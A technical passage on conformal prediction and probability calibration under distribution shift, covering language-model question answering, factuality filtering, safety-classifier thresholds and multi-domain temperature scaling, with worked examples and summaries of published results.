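To form a prediction set for a multiple-choice question, the analyst gives the question to a language model and records the logit, a raw numerical output, for each option letter. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. As in the hospital example, the set contains every option for which one minus the probability is at most the threshold. If the probabilities are 62%, 25%, 9% and 4% and the threshold is 0.8, the set contains the first two options.

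Exam subjects can serve as sources. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. With a 90% target, coverage was close to 90% when the calibration and test questions came from the same subject. It was about 83% when the calibration questions came from high-school computer science and the test questions from business ethics. Coverage fell less between related subjects on which the model was about equally accurate, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

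Calibrating across subjects is simpler than calibrating across hospitals if the language model wasn't trained on the calibration questions. Leaving a subject out then doesn't change the model, so pooled and leave-one-source-out scores are identical. The analyst only has to decide how to weight the subjects and how much weight to put at infinity for an unseen subject. Hierarchical conformal prediction can use every subject for calibration. With 16 known subjects, its threshold is finite at a 90% coverage target but infinite at 95%. However, the model's training text may include the benchmark questions, and the analyst may be unable to check.

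Further training on particular tasks may weaken this advantage. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) compares two versions of a model that chooses among 12 options, both calibrated for 90% coverage on one kind of question and tested on another. The original version covered 98.6% of the new kind, but its prediction sets averaged 5.9 options, too many to be of much use. The fine-tuned version covered 94.6% of new questions of the kind used for calibration, but only 84.1% of the other kind. Recalibrating it on 60 questions of that other kind raised coverage there to 87.5%. The remaining shortfall could be chance, because coverage after calibrating on 60 questions has a standard deviation of about 4 points.

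Coverage can change when a model's settings change, even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the model's numerical precision and the randomness of its output after calibration. Across eight language models, four benchmarks and 12 configurations, they found that tests that keep the settings fixed can substantially overstate coverage in use. Compressing a model to save memory after calibration in effect creates a new source.

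### Weighting questions by their text

Reweighting looks promising for exam questions, because the right answer to a question doesn't depend on the subject under which it is filed. The difficulty is estimating the weights from text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use the following method:

1. Convert each question into a list of 384 numbers with an embedding model, which places questions with similar meanings close together.
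2. Train a classifier to tell the calibration questions from an unlabelled batch of questions in the new subject. Convert its probabilities into a weight ŵᵢ for each calibration question, as in weighted conformal prediction.
3. Put a weight of λ at infinity. By default, λ is the largest of the ŵᵢ.
4. Set the threshold from the weighted scores in the usual way, and use it for every question in the new subject.

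The third step is regularization. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction puts the new question's own weight at infinity, and that weight can be very large. Suppose 90 calibration questions each have a weight of 0.5 and ten each have a weight of 4, for a total of 85. A new question with a weight of 50 would put 50/135, or 37%, of the total weight at infinity, so its prediction set at a 90% target would contain every option. Regularizing with λ = 4 puts only 4/89, or 4.5%, at infinity.

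If λ is too small, coverage may fall below the target. The coverage proof compares the actual threshold with the one that would result if the new question were swapped with a calibration question. The actual threshold is guaranteed to be at least as high only if the weight on infinity is at least as large as the weight on any calibration question.

The proof gives a lower bound like that of Barber and colleagues, but it allows the weights to depend on the questions. The distances in the bound are still unknown. The method also lacks the exact guarantee of weighted conformal prediction, because a fixed λ can put too little weight at infinity for a very unusual question.

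Lin and colleagues tested the method on six-option MMLU questions divided into 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs, with a 90% target. They used 16 open models from nine families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, which are much weaker than current models.

With standard calibration, every model had pairs of subjects with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs were below 90%. The new method raised every model's median coverage and left fewer pairs below 90%, but its prediction sets were modestly larger. Coverage rose most for the pairs with the lowest coverage under standard calibration, and hardly changed for pairs where it was already sufficient.

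Lin and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the method does more than enlarge every set. The pattern is suggestive, but enlarging every set would also raise low coverage more than coverage already near 100%. A fairer baseline would be standard calibration at a stricter target, chosen to give sets of the same average size as the method's.

They also describe the method as becoming more cautious when all the calibration weights are low, but this isn't true with the default λ, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter. If the classifier separates the subjects perfectly and gives every calibration question a weight of 0.01, then λ is also 0.01 and the threshold is the same as with standard calibration. The analyst therefore gets no extra protection when the subjects barely overlap, which is when the calibration questions are least relevant.

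The results were similar with three embedding models and three types of classifier. Multiplying the default λ by less than 1 led to under-coverage for some pairs with large shifts, while multiplying it by 2 or 5 enlarged the sets quickly for little extra coverage.

Another approach is to change the score. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, combine how often a model gives an answer with how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about that answer, measured at each layer of the network. They report a better trade-off between set size and miss rate than with scores based only on the output, most clearly when the calibration and test questions came from different disciplines. They don't claim that this restores the guarantee.

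### Open-ended answers

When a question has no list of options, the analyst can sample several answers from the model and build the prediction set from those. If none of the sampled answers is right for 15% of questions, coverage cannot exceed 85% at any threshold. A harder source can therefore make a 90% target unattainable, even if the analyst recalibrates on that source, unless the model produces more or better samples.

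*SConU* (2025) tests whether the model's uncertainty about each new question is unusual compared with the calibration questions, so that the analyst can set unusual ones aside. This can catch some unfamiliar questions, but it may miss questions on a new subject if the model answers them wrongly with no more uncertainty than it had on the calibration questions.

Factuality filtering splits longer answers into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those with low scores. The threshold is chosen using calibration questions with checked claims, with the aim that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims written by smaller open models. The share of answers with only true claims fell below the target, especially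 when the target was high, and the drop was largest for mathematics problems. Some scoring methods remained reliable with one model, but they deleted many true claims and were not consistently reliable with other models.

Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and factuality fell sharply. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data restored factuality to the target, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers. An empty answer counts as factual, so a filter can meet its target even when it leaves the user with no information.

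The size of the loss can depend on the direction of the transfer. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) studies a method that certifies the opening steps of a model's reasoning as free of errors, with a 5% limit on the risk of a mistake. When calibrated on arithmetic and used on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the method had a risk of 14.8%. In the other direction, the risk was close to 5%.

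A threshold with a large safety margin can also work on a different dataset. In *CARE* (2026), a system for summarizing medical records had a 15% limit on violations of its standard for omissions. In 20 transfers of thresholds between datasets, the violation rate stayed within the limit 19 times and reached 15.5% once. The thresholds had kept violations far enough below the limit on their original datasets to offset most of the shift, but no theorem guarantees that such a margin will be large enough.

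Continuing feedback from the new source offers better protection. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a method that keeps adjusting the rule for when a model should decline to answer. Errors stayed close to the target when the questions changed from general knowledge to medicine, although the method became less efficient.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier flags harmful requests to a language model. Developers often set its threshold so that it flags no more than a small share of harmless requests, such as 5%. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of harmless examples' scores is essentially split conformal calibration, and it depends just as much on the calibration data resembling the data in use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) notes that curated harmless prompts can differ greatly from real users' messages, so the same threshold may flag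 a very different share of each.

A threshold set on one dataset can flag far too many harmless inputs on another. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tests classifiers built on two vision-language models, with thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless inputs. On a different dataset, these thresholds flagged too many harmless inputs in 20 of 32 configurations, up to 79% for one model and 67% for the other. Resetting the thresholds with harmless examples from the new dataset fixed the problem in every configuration.

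Even with new labels, a system may answer too few requests to be useful. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough to meet a required precision, the share of answers that are right. When 30% of requests fell outside the topics the system could handle, precision dropped to 75.3% with the old threshold. Exact reweighting for this label shift restored it to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. Under a 5% concept shift, new labels restored precision to 91.3% by roughly halving the share of requests answered. Under a 10% concept shift, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

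### Why one temperature can mislead

Many applications use a model's probabilities directly instead of converting them into sets. The usual measure of how accurate these probabilities are is expected calibration error. To compute it, the analyst groups predictions by the model's confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

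Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce this error. If z₁, …, z_J are the logits of the J possible answers, it replaces the probability of answer j with

**pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_J/T))**

The analyst chooses the temperature T that maximizes the probability the model gives to the true answers in a labelled dataset. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident but never changes which answer is most probable.

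Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always gives its choice a probability of 95%. It is right 90% of the time at hospital A and 70% at hospital B, with equal numbers of patients. The temperature fitted on the pooled data is 2.12, which lowers the confidence to 80%. Calibration error is then zero on the pooled data but 10 percentage points at each hospital. The right temperature would be 1.34 at hospital A and 3.47 at hospital B. At a new hospital where the model is right 60% of the time, the error is 20 points.

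Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found the same pattern in ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 76 domains, one for the originals and one for each of 75 combinations of distortion and severity. Using a single temperature for all the domains gave a much lower calibration error on the pooled images than on the individual domains.

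### Fitting across several domains

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, proposed calibrating a model in each known domain simultaneously. If 85% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the model may be relying on features whose meaning differs between hospitals. A model calibrated only on the pooled data may be miscalibrated at each hospital, but one calibrated at both is also calibrated on any mixture of the two.

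One of their methods adjusts the model's probabilities with an increasing function, chosen to minimize the largest error across the known domains. Another adds a penalty for calibration error in each domain during training. For satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region was 32.6% with a standard model, 33.1% after pooled calibration, 37.2% with the first method and 44.2% with the second. For tissue images from an unseen hospital, accuracy was 71.2% with the first method, no better than with pooled calibration, and 75.8% with the second. These accuracy figures don't show whether the probabilities were well calibrated in the new places.

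Yu and colleagues measured calibration error directly. Their method fits a separate temperature in each known domain, then uses linear regression to predict the temperature from the features the network computes for an image, so it can choose a temperature for a new image without labels from that image's domain. The table gives average calibration error, in percentage points, for one type of neural network.

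| Images | Known and new domains | New domains, no correction | New domains, one temperature | New domains, predicted temperatures | Known domains, predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted photographs | 31 and 45 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 | 3.84 |
| Cells under a microscope | 4 and 14 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 | 2.85 |
| Landmarks | 30 and 14 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 | 9.90 |

The gain was largest on the cell images, but the error there was still nearly twice as high in new domains as in known ones. The photographs were an easier test, because the known domains had the mildest and most severe distortions and the new ones lay in between. The method also depends on the features revealing how overconfident the model is. Two hospitals with identical images but different diagnostic standards would get the same temperatures.

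### What later work found for language models

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, extended this idea to language models. They train a small network on many labelled tasks to predict a temperature from the language model's internal features. For a new task, they average the network's predictions over the unlabelled questions and use that average as the temperature for all of them. They report that the network outperforms linear versions, and that one trained with a 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

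Tests of ordinary temperature scaling on new datasets have had mixed results. In *BaseCal* (2026), which used four question-answering datasets, a Llama 3.1 model's calibration error was about 8.9 percentage points higher on average when the temperature was fitted on a different dataset than when it was fitted on the same one. A method trained on questions without labels showed almost no change. But *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that temperature scaling improved calibration on new datasets for Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, though not significantly for Llama 3.1.

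*Baszta* (2026) reports that, for a Polish safety classifier, two other standard corrections fitted on the original data raised the F1 score on a new dataset only from 0.18 to 0.22. Fitting temperatures and thresholds on part of the new dataset gave an F1 score of 0.70 on the rest. The paper describes this as transfer of temperature scaling, but the improvement required labels from the new dataset.

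### Which guarantees exist

None of these multi-domain methods has the finite-sample guarantee of conformal sets. For yes-or-no answers, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that corrections with a fixed formula, such as variants of temperature scaling, cannot guarantee calibration for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Sorting predictions into bins and reporting the observed frequency in each bin can provide this guarantee, with confidence intervals that are valid in finite samples. The basic result assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, but Gupta and colleagues also extend it to covariate shift.

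Wald and colleagues proved that calibration carries over to new domains in a narrow case. The classifier must be linear, and the features must follow normal distributions given the answer. The known domains must differ enough from each other, and there must be more than twice as many of them as unstable features, so ten unstable features require at least 21 domains. The classifier must also be exactly calibrated in each known domain, which no finite dataset can establish. Wald and colleagues regard the theorem mainly as a motivation for their methods.

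Yu and colleagues give a finite-sample bound on how far a correction is from the ideal one in a new domain. The bound depends on the correction's errors in the known domains and on the distance between the new inputs and the closest mixture of inputs from the known domains. But it also includes the error of the best single correction for both the known and new domains, which an analyst cannot calculate without labels from the new domain.

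The rank argument can give a usable limit on calibration error. The analyst fits the correction on some of the sources, measures the calibration error at K others, and takes the ⌈(1 − δ)(K + 1)⌉-th smallest error as the limit. If the new source is exchangeable with those K, its measured error is at most this limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Small samples alone can make this limit high. In a group of ten predictions made with 70% confidence, the share that is correct differs from 70% by about 11 points on average, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.
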